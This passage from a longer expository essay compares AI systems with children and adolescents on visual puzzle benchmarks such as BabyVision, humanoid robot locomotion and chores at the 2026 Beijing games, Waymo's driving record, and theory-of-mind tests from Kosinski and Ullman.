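- permanence: objects don't appear or disappear without cause
- immutability: objects keep properties such as their shape
- continuity: objects move along unbroken paths
- solidity: objects don't pass through each other

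Adults were almost always right, while most models scored around 50%, no better than guessing. These were the models of 2025, and stronger video models have come out since. Psychologists have evidence that infants grasp these principles in simple scenes, but we can't infer from that how a four-year-old would do on these harder videos.

### BabyVision: 388 puzzles for the eye

BabyVision draws on the same infant research but asks questions about still pictures rather than showing moving objects. Chen and colleagues argue that people learn to see before they learn to talk, and that AI systems have developed in the opposite order. In support, they cite the drawbridge experiment as showing that babies understand hidden objects by three to four months, although the babies in it were five months old.

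The 388 items come in 22 types, which fall into four categories. About a third are multiple choice, and the rest require the model to supply an answer, such as a number. The scores below are percentages from January 2026, with each model on its highest reasoning setting.

| Category | Example | Items | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine discrimination | find the one figure that differs | 163 | 92.3 | 53.7 | 27.3 |
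| Visual tracking | follow a line through a tangle | 83 | 94.6 | 43.4 | 34.9 |
| Spatial perception | count the blocks in a stack | 91 | 94.7 | 46.2 | 35.2 |
| Pattern recognition | continue a series of rotated shapes | 51 | 97.8 | 53.9 | 54.9 |
| All | | 388 | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 |

The paper swaps Gemini's scores for fine discrimination and spatial perception, but its results for the individual puzzle types add up to the figures here. The other models did worse. Doubao 1.8 scored 30.2% overall, Grok 4 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.5 14.2%. The best open-weight model, a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, scored 22.2%.

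The averages don't show how widely scores varied between models and tasks. Gemini scored 83.3% on one kind of line-following puzzle, while most models scored near zero. On another kind, Gemini scored only 13.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 31.6%. No model scored above 21.2% at counting stacked blocks, while the adults scored 100%.

Chen and colleagues found that Gemini lost visual detail in several kinds of puzzle when it put what it saw into words, a problem they call the verbalization bottleneck. In one puzzle, three curving lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three colored bins. Gemini described each route in words, switched lines where two of them crossed, and put the cup and the apple core in each other's bins. In another, which required choosing a missing piece, Gemini compared the options by their "shoulders" and "necks" and missed the exact outline.

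Some of the puzzles are too hard for babies. Even the adults, 16 people with at least a bachelor's degree, scored only 77.8% at working out how a flat pattern folds into a cube and 80% at finding identical figures among similar ones.

### Where the "baby" comes in

To decide what to test, Chen and colleagues consulted textbooks for children under 12 and standardized tests of visual development. They picked about 100 example pictures and searched the web for similar ones, which gave them about 4,000 candidates. Annotators wrote the questions and solutions, and two experts had to agree on each answer. The word "Baby" in the name therefore describes the test's inspiration more than its content. For example, one type of puzzle involves finding the shortest route on a metro map.

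No children took the full benchmark either. In a separate pilot, Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the puzzles to 80 children from one school, with 20 children each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Each group had a 45-minute lesson to finish. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro beat the three-year-olds but scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds.

This is better evidence than the three children in KidVis, but it rests on only 20 questions. Each is worth five points, so Gemini's 20-point gap comes to about four questions, and a different set could have changed it considerably. The questions average 26 words, which a three-year-old can't read, so an adult presumably read them aloud.

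The abstract overstates these results when it says even three-year-olds solve the tasks "effortlessly". If Gemini was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds, it scored 80% at most. The three-year-olds scored lower than Gemini, so on average they missed at least a fifth of the puzzles. The abstract also puts Gemini's score of 49.7% next to the claim that it lags behind six-year-olds, but that score is for 388 puzzles and the children did only 20, so nobody knows what six-year-olds would score on the whole set. The same problem affects every later score.

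*Easy for Children, Hard for AI* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents a similar benchmark, ChildBench. It has 5,346 items in ten tasks, covering spatial and visual reasoning, telling pictures apart, counting and visual tracking. Five-year-olds scored 96%, and the best small model scored 52.01%.

That model had 7 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues had tuned it for the test with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. It still fell strikingly short. But it was small even for its time, so its score is weak evidence of what the largest systems could do. As in KidVis, the children got nearly everything right, so matching their scores wouldn't show what age a model's abilities correspond to.

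### The scores through 2026

BabyVision scores rose quickly after January. In July, Kimi (2026), the model brand of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, published results for its new Kimi K3 and several competitors, all of which could write and run Python code during the test. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 90.5%. This result is marked "with fallback", meaning an older Claude model may have answered if Fable 5 refused a request.

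The best score was 49.7% at first and 90.5% six months later, but the two aren't directly comparable because the test conditions were different. Chen and colleagues gave the models only the picture and the question. In August, Alibaba published some scores for its Qwen models both with and without code.

| Published | Model | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7% | |
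| July | Claude Fable 5 | | 90.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | | 88.9% |
| July | Kimi K3 | | 85.7% |
| July | GPT-5.5 | | 83.6% |
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 | | 81.2% |
| August | Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% |
| August | Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7% | 70.4% |
| August | Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | |
| August | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.6% | |

Without code, the top score in this table rose from 49.7% to 65.7% in seven months. That is a large gain, especially as Qwen3.8-27B has only 27 billion parameters, but it is still far below the adults' 94.1%. Claude Fable 5's 90.5% with code doesn't show whether it would beat 65.7% without code, because the benefit of code varies so much between models.

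The developers ran these tests themselves, and each had a product to promote. Qwen's figure of 12.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 can be roughly checked against the 14.2% that Chen and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 4.5. The two figures are close, so the two teams probably ran the test in much the same way.

### Does it still count if the model writes code?

A model can use Python to crop and enlarge part of a picture, sharpen the contrast, or measure the distance between two points. It can also have a program solve the whole problem. To solve a maze, for example, a program can turn the picture into a grid of open and blocked squares and mark the entrance 0. It marks the open squares next to the entrance 1, their unmarked open neighbors 2, and so on until it reaches the exit. Following the numbers back down from the exit gives the shortest route. If the program has identified the walls correctly,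 it will always find the way, but it doesn't follow the path by eye as a child does.

Enlarging a picture is more like what children do, since they can lean in for a closer look. It deals with blur, the sort of obstacle Firestone wants testers to remove. Children also trace lines with a finger, so there is a good case for letting a model mark the picture. The maze program goes further and replaces the ability the puzzle is meant to test.

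The Qwen results suggest that code can matter as much as vision. Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.7-Plus scored only one point apart without code, but using it eliminated 58% of the first model's errors and only 16% of the second's. If both see about equally well, most of the resulting 15-point gap comes from how well they use code. The effect also depends on the test. In Moonshot's results, Python doubled Claude Fable 5's score from 23% to 46% on ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual questions, but added only about five points on MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions with pictures.

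A model that can analyze images with code still has to see well enough to know where to look and what to measure. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models on 161 questions about scientific images, three times each, with code and image-inspection tools. The best model in November, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 64% of the questions correctly all three times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, though Claude used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol. Artificial Analysis found that models often got questions wrong even after inspecting an image at length.

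Letting models draw their answers doesn't easily solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of their puzzles for image generators, which had to circle the answer or trace the path on the picture. The best model, NanoBanana-Pro, got 18.3% right and solved none of the mazes.

Which score to use depends on the claim. A test of whether a machine can read wiring diagrams at work should let it use code, because it will have code there. Comparing a machine's vision with a child's requires a score obtained without code, or with tools that only let the model enlarge the picture and draw on it. Claude Fable 5's score of 90.5% with unrestricted Python therefore doesn't show that it sees better than a six-year-old.

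### Was the gap ever fundamental?

Chen and colleagues concluded that progress would "likely require architectural innovations", meaning changes to the basic design of the models so that they keep visual detail while they reason. Part of their evidence came from training a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on 1,400 similar puzzles, rewarding it for right answers. Its BabyVision score rose only from 13.1% to 17.9%, and its visual tracking score fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. They suggested that the training mainly encouraged longer reasoning in words, which is little help in following a line.

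The later Qwen results are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Without code, Qwen3.6-27B scored 28.9% and Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.7%. The two models are the same size, and Qwen says the newer one is built on the architecture of Qwen3.5, which predates both. Most of the gain therefore probably came from better training, and the failed experiment may show only that 1,400 puzzles were too few or the model was too small. When Chen and colleagues presented *BabyVision* at the 2026 ICML conference, the abstract still described current models as lacking "fundamental visual primitives", the basic building blocks of sight. That was a fair description of the models they tested in January, but a poor guide to how long the weakness would last.

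The rise may also overstate how much the models' vision has improved. Chen and colleagues put the benchmark online, so its pictures and answers may have ended up in training data. Developers who report a BabyVision score at every launch also have a reason to train on similar puzzles, and a model can get much better at 22 kinds of puzzle without its vision improving as much. Small differences between sets of puzzles can also affect scores. Before its extra training, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 34.2% of the training puzzles but only 13.1% of those in BabyVision, although Chen and colleagues had collected both sets in much the same way.

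Other tests from 2026 do show weaknesses. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many image problems that the best models could not solve a year earlier, but that their geometric reasoning was still about as good as a young child's. The article suggests, as Chen and colleagues did, that much further progress may require a new architecture. On PerceptionBench, Moonshot's own test of basic visual skills, GPT-5.6 Sol came first in July with 59.7%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 57.2%. Moonshot gave no human score, so the test may just be hard. In June, every model Tan and colleagues tested was still near chance at mental rotation.

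A better check would be to give the newest models new puzzles of the same 22 types, without letting them use code. A model that scores 65% on the published set and about the same on the new one has learned something general about such pictures, while a sharp drop would mean that much of the rise in scores came from practice on the test. Giving the new puzzles to children of several ages would also show what age a BabyVision score corresponds to.

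## Can robots do the physical tasks an adolescent can do?

At a competition in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid robot ran 100 meters in 8.64 seconds, beating Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58 seconds, according to Global Times' *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026). At the same event, the robots on a 400-meter obstacle course had people steering them by remote control. A teenager who crosses a rocky stream has nobody to do the steering, and needs several abilities besides speed:

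1. perceiving the obstacle
2. judging whether their own body can get past it
3. choosing a way over, under or around it
4. making the movement
5. recovering from a slip

A robot can be good at some parts of a physical task and bad at others. Its makers can also do part of the work for it, for example by giving it a map. A finishing time doesn't show which parts the robot did itself, so a comparison with adolescents has to look at each part separately. Psychologists who study babies have a good way to examine judgment separately.

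### How Adolph separates judgment from movement

Karen Adolph, a psychologist at New York University, studies how babies deal with adjustable slopes, gaps and drop-offs. In *Specificity of Learning* (Adolph, 2000), 19 nine-month-olds faced a gap of up to 90 cm with a toy on the other side. An experimenter stayed close enough to catch any baby who fell.

Adolph first found the widest gap each baby could cross at least two times out of three. After a success, she made the gap 6 cm wider. After a fall or a refusal, she repeated the same gap, gave the baby an easy one to keep it interested, and then tried one 4 cm narrower than the gap it had failed. Once she had this limit, she offered gaps 6, 12 and 18 cm wider, as well as the full 90 cm, and recorded how often the baby tried to cross.

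By her standard, a baby's judgment is perfect if, at every gap size,

P(refuse) = P(fall)

where P(refuse) is how often the baby declines to try, and P(fall) is how likely it is to fall if it does try. A baby who would almost certainly fall should almost always refuse. Because P(fall) depends on the baby's own strength and balance, a weak crawler can do as well on this measure as a strong one.

Each baby took the test both sitting and crawling. On average, they had been sitting for 104 days but crawling for only 45. On trials with gaps beyond their limit, they fell 19% of the time when sitting and 61% when crawling. Six of them tried every gap while crawling, even the 90 cm one. Falling taught them little, since babies tried the same gap again 88% of the time when it came up straight after a fall.

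With more practice, babies become good judges of what they can do. In *Learning to Move* (2008), Adolph describes putting lead-weighted shoulder packs on babies who had been walking for some time. The packs reduced the steepest slope they could walk down by 4 or 5 degrees, and babies wearing them refused slopes that they would try in a light pack. They can't have been following a simple rule such as "20 degrees is safe", because the same slope was safe in one pack and dangerous in the other.

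Good judgment also includes finding another way down. Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016), in *Decisions at the Brink*, tested 30 babies on an adjustable drop-off while their mothers either encouraged them or told them to stay put. Experienced 18-month-old walkers sat and scooted or backed down feet first on 48% of trials, though no mother had suggested it, compared with 11% for 12-month-olds who had only just learned to walk. The new walkers stepped off a 90 cm drop on 45% of trials when their mothers encouraged them and on 30% when their mothers told them not to.

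An older version of this test shows how a safety measure can spoil the result. In the "visual cliff", a sheet of glass covers the drop. In one study, 11 of the 17 babies whose mothers looked frightened went past the edge and then turned back. The researchers counted them as having avoided the cliff, but Karasik and colleagues point out that they would have fallen without the glass. A robot in a safety harness could likewise be credited with avoiding a fall that only the harness prevented.

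### What humanoid robots could do in 2026

The table gives some of the main results of 2026. "Probably" marks an inference from how such robots and contests usually work.

| Test | Did the robot know the course? | Was a person steering? | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, January | it had practiced on simulated stairs | probably | 0 of 20 |
| 1.3 km outdoor route, May | probably not | probably | none in one run |
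| Wild grassland, May | no | probably | 0 of 20 |
| 400 m flat race, August | yes, from a 3D map | only to start and stop it | no rate reported |
| 400 m obstacle race, August | its team probably did | yes, throughout | no rate reported |
| Household chores, August | its team probably knew the kinds of task | apparently not | no rate reported |

The first three results come from research papers. In each, researchers trained a controller, the program that moves the robot's joints, and put it on a humanoid robot that could see the ground ahead. Humanoids have lagged behind four-legged robots at using vision to cross terrain. *Perceptive Humanoid Parkour* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of controlling the whole body at once, and notes that earlier vision-guided humanoids mostly climbed stairs, walked on scattered footholds or stepped onto low platforms.

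In *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), a robot went up stairs ten times and down stairs ten times without falling. The researchers also tested a version of the controller without their method for avoiding the edges of steps. In simulation, this version succeeded more than 99.8% of the time in both directions. On real stairs, it succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts going up and only 6 of 10 going down. A success rate from simulation alone can therefore be badly misleading.

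*SSR* (2026) is the most impressive of the three. Its robot crossed a 90 cm gap and climbed a 45 cm platform, neither of which was in its training, with high success rates over 20 trials each. It also walked 1.3 km through an industrial park in 40 minutes without a misstep. That is about 2 km an hour, less than half the usual walking speed of an adolescent, but over varied ground. *ParkourFormer* (2026) reports 20 successes out of 20 on wild grassland. That figure is less reliable, because the paper also says the success rates for its natural outdoor terrains are blank until the trials are done.

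These are small samples. A robot that fell on 14% of staircases, a rate that would call for a doctor's visit in a teenager, would still have about a 5% chance of completing 20 trials without a fall (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

These controllers usually follow a direction and speed set by a person or another program. They place the robot's feet and keep it balanced, which is hard, but they probably don't choose the route. The tests also leave out the judgment that Adolph measured. *Hiking in the Wild* counted a trial as a success only if the robot reached the end and stopped without falling, so a robot that stopped early to avoid a dangerous step would have failed.

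### The Beijing games

The other results come from the second World Humanoid Robot Games, where 666 teams entered 2,056 robots. The new 400-meter obstacle race had 16 obstacles, including a crawl tunnel, a set of posts to step across, and the swinging tires and lopsided seesaw shown in Xinhua's photo report *机器人障碍赛亮出“真功夫”* (2026). The winner took 4 minutes 11.44 seconds, and the next two robots finished within 22 seconds of it. The best time over 400 meters without obstacles was 38.15 seconds.

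Every robot in the obstacle final was remote-controlled, according to CCTV News' *视频丨从“会走”到“能爬” 机器人400米障碍赛24日完赛* (2026). The operator could see the seesaw, decide how to approach it and line the robot up, so the result mostly measures the robot's movement and balance and the operator's skill. The rules also let a robot that failed at one of the last three obstacles skip it for a penalty of two and a half minutes.

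Beijing News' *机器人如何完成一场自主奔跑？* (2026) explains that robots had to run the flat races without help once an operator had given the command to start. They already had a three-dimensional map of the hall, which let them locate themselves to within centimeters and follow a planned path. In 2025, most of the autonomous robots had instead tracked the lane markings visually, and many had drifted off course. The map made the robots more reliable but removed much of the need to perceive their surroundings, so a robot running this way might not detect an obstacle such as a schoolbag on the track.

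Randolph (2026) reports in *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* that most of the robots in the 100 meters on the first day could not stop and hit the padded wall beyond the finish, and one caught fire. The article also quotes Brooks, who repeated his warning about confusing performance with competence after a robot beat the human half-marathon record in April. A teenager who can run a fast 100 meters can usually also stop, turn around and climb over a fence.

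In *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), a developer of the winning robot says that falling is normal in competition and that the robots train to get up again quickly. This training is sensible, since toddlers also fall often. According to Adolph, 14-month-olds fall about 15 times an hour while taking more than 2,000 steps, usually without harm. A robot's fall is more serious, however, because the robot is heavy and expensive and may land on someone.

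In *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026), an engineer at the robot maker Unitree told Yicai Global that failures on the obstacle course came mostly from poor balance, timing and coordination. That fits with human operators steering the robots, since the operators handled the perception and decisions that might otherwise have gone wrong.

### Household chores

The games also had events set in homes, restaurants and shops. These could involve up to 20 or 30 minutes of continuous work, and Global Times describes them as tests of whether robots could complete a series of tasks autonomously. In the home event, robots had to tidy things away, handle clothes, respond to a new instruction partway through and then go back to the task they had left. The company Galbot won gold in the home, restaurant and retail events.

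This is much closer to Brooks's goal of a six-year-old's dexterity than a sprint is, and many ten-year-olds find it hard to go back to an interrupted chore. But a gold medal shows only that one robot did better than the others. The reports don't include how often the winner dropped something or needed help, and no children did the same chores. Another Unitree engineer told Yicai Global that robots at the games stopped mid-movement, misjudged where their targets were and failed to grasp objects. Li Jian, a professor at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Zhang and Chen that it will be some time before humanoid robots enter homes in large numbers.

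A better test of chores would include some that the robot should refuse, such as the one involving the loose ladder in Sloman's scenario. A tester could offer the robot increasingly tall stacks of plates, find the tallest it can carry safely, and then see whether it tries to carry taller ones. This test adapts Adolph's procedure and would work just as well with adolescents.

### LeCun's ten-year-old and seventeen-year-old

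Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, uses how quickly young people learn physical tasks to show what AI lacks. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) wrote that any ten-year-old can learn to clear the dinner table "in one shot", and that any seventeen-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours of training. He gives no data for either claim, and "any" is too strong, since plenty of seventeen-year-olds need more than 20 hours. But it is hard to deny that adolescents learn such tasks quickly.

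The robots in Beijing don't refute the first example, because their teams had prepared them for the event. LeCun's ten-year-old can clear the table after seeing it done once. To match that, a robot would have to enter a house it had never seen, watch someone clear the table, and clear it after the next meal without breaking much.

The driving example is older. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) claims that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while the best self-driving systems need millions or billions of labeled examples and millions of practice runs in simulation, and still drive less reliably than people. LeCun repeated the comparison of learning time in February 2026, when he told a conference in India that no self-driving car can teach itself to drive in 20 hours as a 17-year-old can, according to Gairola (2026), in *Yann LeCun Says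 LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful*.

The second claim is now out of date, at least where the robotaxi company Waymo operates. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver up to June 2026, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The company did the analysis itself, but the sample is far larger than in any other test of a robot against people. The gap would probably be wider against seventeen-year-olds, because new drivers crash more often than experienced ones.

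The 270 million miles are not evidence against the first claim, because they measure how well the cars drive, not how much practice they needed, which was certainly far more than 20 hours. Whether a comparison should count practice is a separate question, and someone choosing a taxi has no reason to care how much the car needed.

Waymo maps the areas it serves in detail beforehand, so the roads are partly known, but the traffic is different on every trip. The cars drive themselves, though staff can advise them when they get stuck.

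In November, Waymo's cars mishandled road conditions that the map did not show. Three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the repeated entries into work zones "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets, for the second time that year, but kept driving on city streets. The company says that nobody was hurt and that its cars hit nothing.

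Most seventeen-year-olds would probably have known better, since cones, workers and a row of police cars are strong hints to anyone who understands what they are for. But people drive into roadworks too, and a fair comparison needs the rate per mile for both, which can't be worked out from four incidents.

The incidents do reveal a weakness that doesn't show up in the crash figures. Waymo had already taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May, and the problem came back. Waymo's cars run largely the same software, so others are likely to repeat one car's mistake, whereas a teenager who misreads a closure endangers one group of workers and the next teenager may read it correctly. An average over 270 million miles can be excellent even if the cars keep failing in one rare situation, so a test of driving against adolescents should report rare situations separately.

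### Does a physical task belong in an intelligence test?

The case against including physical tasks is that failing one doesn't necessarily show a lack of intelligence. A robot may compute the right way to cross a gap and still fail because a motor overheats. A teenager who uses a wheelchair would fail Beijing's obstacle course at the first high platform, but nobody would conclude that the teenager was unintelligent. Psychologists already allow for physical limits by giving children who can't use their hands tasks that need only speech or eye movements, and the same allowance should apply to machines.

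Turing took much the same view in 1950. He didn't want to penalize a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a person for losing a race against an airplane. He also wrote that someone educating a child machine need not worry too much about its legs and eyes. His example was Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two but could still be educated because she and her teacher found a way to communicate.

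People who think intelligence needs a body reply that this treats the body as a mere tool of the mind. They think much of what we call understanding comes from moving around and seeing what happens. Brooks wants AI researchers to "ground everything in perception and action in the world", though he allows that this world could be digital.

The best-known evidence comes from a 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein kept pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions in a kind of carousel. One kitten walked and pulled the other around in a small basket, so both saw much the same things. Later, the kittens that had walked avoided a visual cliff but the ones that had only ridden did not, so seeing was apparently not enough without acting. However, the passive kittens caught up after only two days of moving about freely.

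Research on babies supports the same conclusion. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* describes a study in which babies who had recently started crawling sat in a room with moving side walls. The more a baby's body swayed in response to the walls, the more likely the baby was to avoid a drop-off. The paper presents this as a sign that crawling teaches babies to use vision for balance and so makes them wary of heights, though a correlation can't prove it. Adolph's results show that this learning is specific to each posture. Babies who had learned what they could do while sitting had to learn it again when they crawled, and again when they walked. If they had learned that people fall into holes, they could have used that knowledge in any posture.

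LeCun makes a more general argument from quantities of data. In a Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and takes in about 20 megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10¹⁵ bytes in total. That is about 50 times the 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text he compared it with, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. He concluded that most of what we know comes from observing and interacting with the world, not from language.

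This doesn't follow from the numbers alone. Children who are blind from birth get none of those bytes and still learn to talk, reason and find their way around. They do touch things and move, so their case is better evidence for the importance of a body than for the importance of visual data. But V-JEPA, which has no body, learned to tell possible from impossible events in simple scenes just by watching videos, and AI systems that have never touched anything proved famous theorems in 2026. Defenders of embodiment can rightly answer that these systems learned from text by people who had bodies, but that still means a machine can get a good deal of intelligence secondhand.

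The evidence therefore suggests that some abilities, such as judging what one can safely climb, depend on experience of moving, but it doesn't show that all intelligence does. It also doesn't settle what to test, because an ability that needs a body to develop can sometimes be measured without one. Testing systems without bodies would show whether they lack such abilities, but the test would be pointless under a rule that only robots can be intelligent.

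Adolph's method lets testers use physical tasks fairly. They score judgment and choice of route relative to what each body can do, and report the movement separately. A teenager in a wheelchair who sees three steps, knows the chair can't take them and goes around by the ramp gets full marks for judgment. A robot with weak legs that does the same also gets full marks. A robot that can jump far but leaps at every gap, including those it can't clear, scores badly on judgment.

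A system with no body has no physical limits of its own to judge, but a tester could show it a gap, describe a person and ask whether that person could cross it. Adolescents can answer a similar question about themselves without moving. In *Mind the Gap*, children, teenagers and adults judged gaps in virtual reality. The tasks would still differ, because the system would have only a description of the person, while a teenager has years of experience with their own legs.

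## Can AI systems read social cues as children and adolescents do?

AI systems now pass most written tests of social understanding and outscore adults on some, but they do much worse when they have to spot the social cue themselves. *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025) describes a test in which people and models had to say which object a person in a picture was looking at. With four objects to choose from, people were right 76% of the time, compared with 31% for GPT-5.2 and 25% for random guessing.

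### False beliefs, from age four to eight

Many of the written tests build on the false-belief task, which Brooks used to describe his eight-year-old. In the best-known version, Sally puts a ball in her box and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own basket. The tester asks where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the box, but children under four usually say the basket, where the ball really is. This is a first-order task because the question is about what one person believes.

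A second-order task asks what one person thinks another person believes. In the usual story, Sally and Anne are in a park, and an ice-cream truck is standing by the fountain:

1. Anne runs home to get her wallet.
2. The ice-cream man tells Sally that he is moving to the swings.
3. On the way he meets Anne and tells her too, but Sally doesn't know this.
4. Sally goes to Anne's house, where Anne's mother says that Anne has gone to buy ice cream.
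5. The tester asks where Sally thinks Anne has gone.

The correct answer is the fountain. A child who answers "the swings" has tracked what Anne knows but not what Sally knows about Anne.

*Social Perspective Taking Is Associated With Self-Reported Prosocial Behavior* (Tamnes, Overbye and colleagues, 2018) gives typical ages of four for the first-order task and seven for the second-order task. For the second-order task, *Do Theory of Mind and Mental Time Travel abilities build on joint cognitive foundations?*, a study of young children, gives a range of four and a half to seven and a half, and *Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood* gives an age of around eight. The stories used in the task differ in length and wording, which probably explains some of the variation. Some psychologists think, based on where babies look, that even 15-month-olds expect people to act on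 false beliefs, but others dispute those results.

### What adolescents are still learning

An eight-year-old who passes both tasks still has a lot to learn about other people. *The Developing Social Brain* (Blakemore, 2010) describes an experiment that shows this, called the director task. The player sees objects on a set of shelves. A "director" stands behind the shelves and can't see into some of the slots because they have a back panel. The director asks for the small ball. The smallest ball is a golf ball, but the director can't see it and so must mean the tennis ball. Even adults often reach for the golf ball.

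Tamnes and colleagues gave a version of this task to 293 people aged 7 to 26, with six seconds for each instruction. A second round had no director, and players had to ignore anything in a slot with a gray back, which required the same choices without thinking about another person. Children made the most errors in both rounds. Adolescents did as well as adults when following the rule about gray slots, but made about 0.4 standard deviations more errors than adults when they had to allow for what the director could see.

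Everyone did the director round first, so adolescents may have caught up partly through practice. But two smaller studies and an earlier one with 177 girls and women also found that adolescents make more of these errors than adults. It seems that adolescents know that other people see different things but don't always use that knowledge when they have to act quickly. *When did you stop speaking to yourself?*, a study of how young people adapt what they say to a listener, similarly found that children entering adolescence did not routinely allow for what the listener knew, even when they had that information.

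Adolescents may also be slower than adults to understand people who hide what they want. In *Adolescents are delayed at inferring complex social intentions in others* (2020), Symeonidou, Dumontheil and colleagues tracked people's eye movements as they listened to short stories. In one, Tom doesn't want anyone to know that his favorite color is pink, and he buys a new car. The screen shows a pink car and a green one. In another version, Tom is open about liking pink. Adults' eye movements began to differ between the two versions when they heard the word "car", but adolescents' did so only at the word "chose", almost two seconds later. On videos of an ordinary false-belief task, adolescents were as quick as adults. Only 52 people took the test involving secrets, and the researchers estimate that they needed at least 100, so this result needs repeating.

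Children take years to learn to understand sarcasm. According to *Children's Comprehension of Irony*, six-year-olds can notice that a speaker means something other than the literal words, but in some studies most children misunderstood irony until the age of nine, and a few studies report frequent failures at 13. Listeners often have to rely on tone of voice. *Children's processing of emotion in ironic language* gives the example of someone telling a friend who has just failed at a sport, "you're really good at that".

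A faux pas is harder still to recognize, because the listener has to keep track of both the speaker, who doesn't realize the remark is hurtful, and the person it hurts. In 1999 Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues tested children aged seven, nine and eleven on stories containing a faux pas and found that they were still improving over those years.

### Kosinski's passes and Ullman's changes

In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported that language models could pass false-belief tasks. The best model, a version of GPT-3.5, got 93% right, which Kosinski compared to a nine-year-old's performance, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026).

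Within weeks, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) showed that small changes to Kosinski's stories could make the same model fail. In one story, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, reads the label. The model had to complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". Ullman changed the story so that Sam had no reason to believe the label, and measured the probability the model assigned to "chocolate".

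| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None (here "chocolate" is right) | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that it holds popcorn, and she believes the friend | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In another story, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. When Ullman asked where Mark thinks the cat is, the model assigned a 99% probability to the basket, although Mark had moved the cat himself. The model seems to have learned that in stories like this, people look in the wrong place.

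The model still answered correctly when the bag was transparent, giving "popcorn" the higher probability when completing a sentence about what Sam was delighted to find and loved eating. Ullman had first reported a failure here too, then traced it to an accidental extra space in the prompt. A model is fragile if a space can change its answer, but the mistake also shows how easily a tester can get a misleading result.

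Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. A machine that gets 100 easy multiplications right and then fails at 213 × 261 has probably memorized a table, and it should not be called 99% able to multiply. The argument is convincing when a model fails consistently, as GPT-3.5 did. A single failure on an odd question would be much weaker evidence, since people make such mistakes too.

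Kosinski argued that either the standard tests are valid and the models have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists need to rethink tests they have used on children for decades. Ullman replied that, because we already know a good deal about how people arrive at their answers, a test can be valid for people but not for machines, which is again the problem of measurement invariance.

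Kosinski published a stricter version of the test in 2024. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks for it, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Each task had eight versions, including some in which the character is not mistaken, and a model had to get all eight right to pass. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. The model that had scored 93% in the first study passed only 20%. Part of that drop comes from the stricter scoring, because a model that gets each version right 93% of the time, independently, will get all eight right only 56% of the time (0.93⁸ ≈ 0.56). The rest suggests that the model had been relying on the familiar form of the story.

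### Eleven models against children

Kosinski took the children's ages from earlier research. In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), Van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues gave children and models the same questions. The 37 younger children, aged seven and eight, answered questions about the Sally-Anne and ice-cream stories and a set called Strange Stories. In one of these, a girl who wanted a rabbit for Christmas gets a pile of books instead and says she is happy with them. The 36 older children, aged nine and ten, heard long stories and judged statements such as "Helen thought Sam did not believe that she knew the location of the store".

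The researchers tested eleven models in late spring 2023. Most scored below the children overall, but the largest models trained to follow instructions scored above them, and GPT-4 did best by a wide margin. To test how much the models' scores depended on familiar wording, the researchers wrote one version of each Sally-Anne and Strange Stories item with new names and objects, and another with a new plot. Even GPT-4 scored well below the children on second-order stories with a new plot, but new plots made almost no difference to the large models' scores on Strange Stories.

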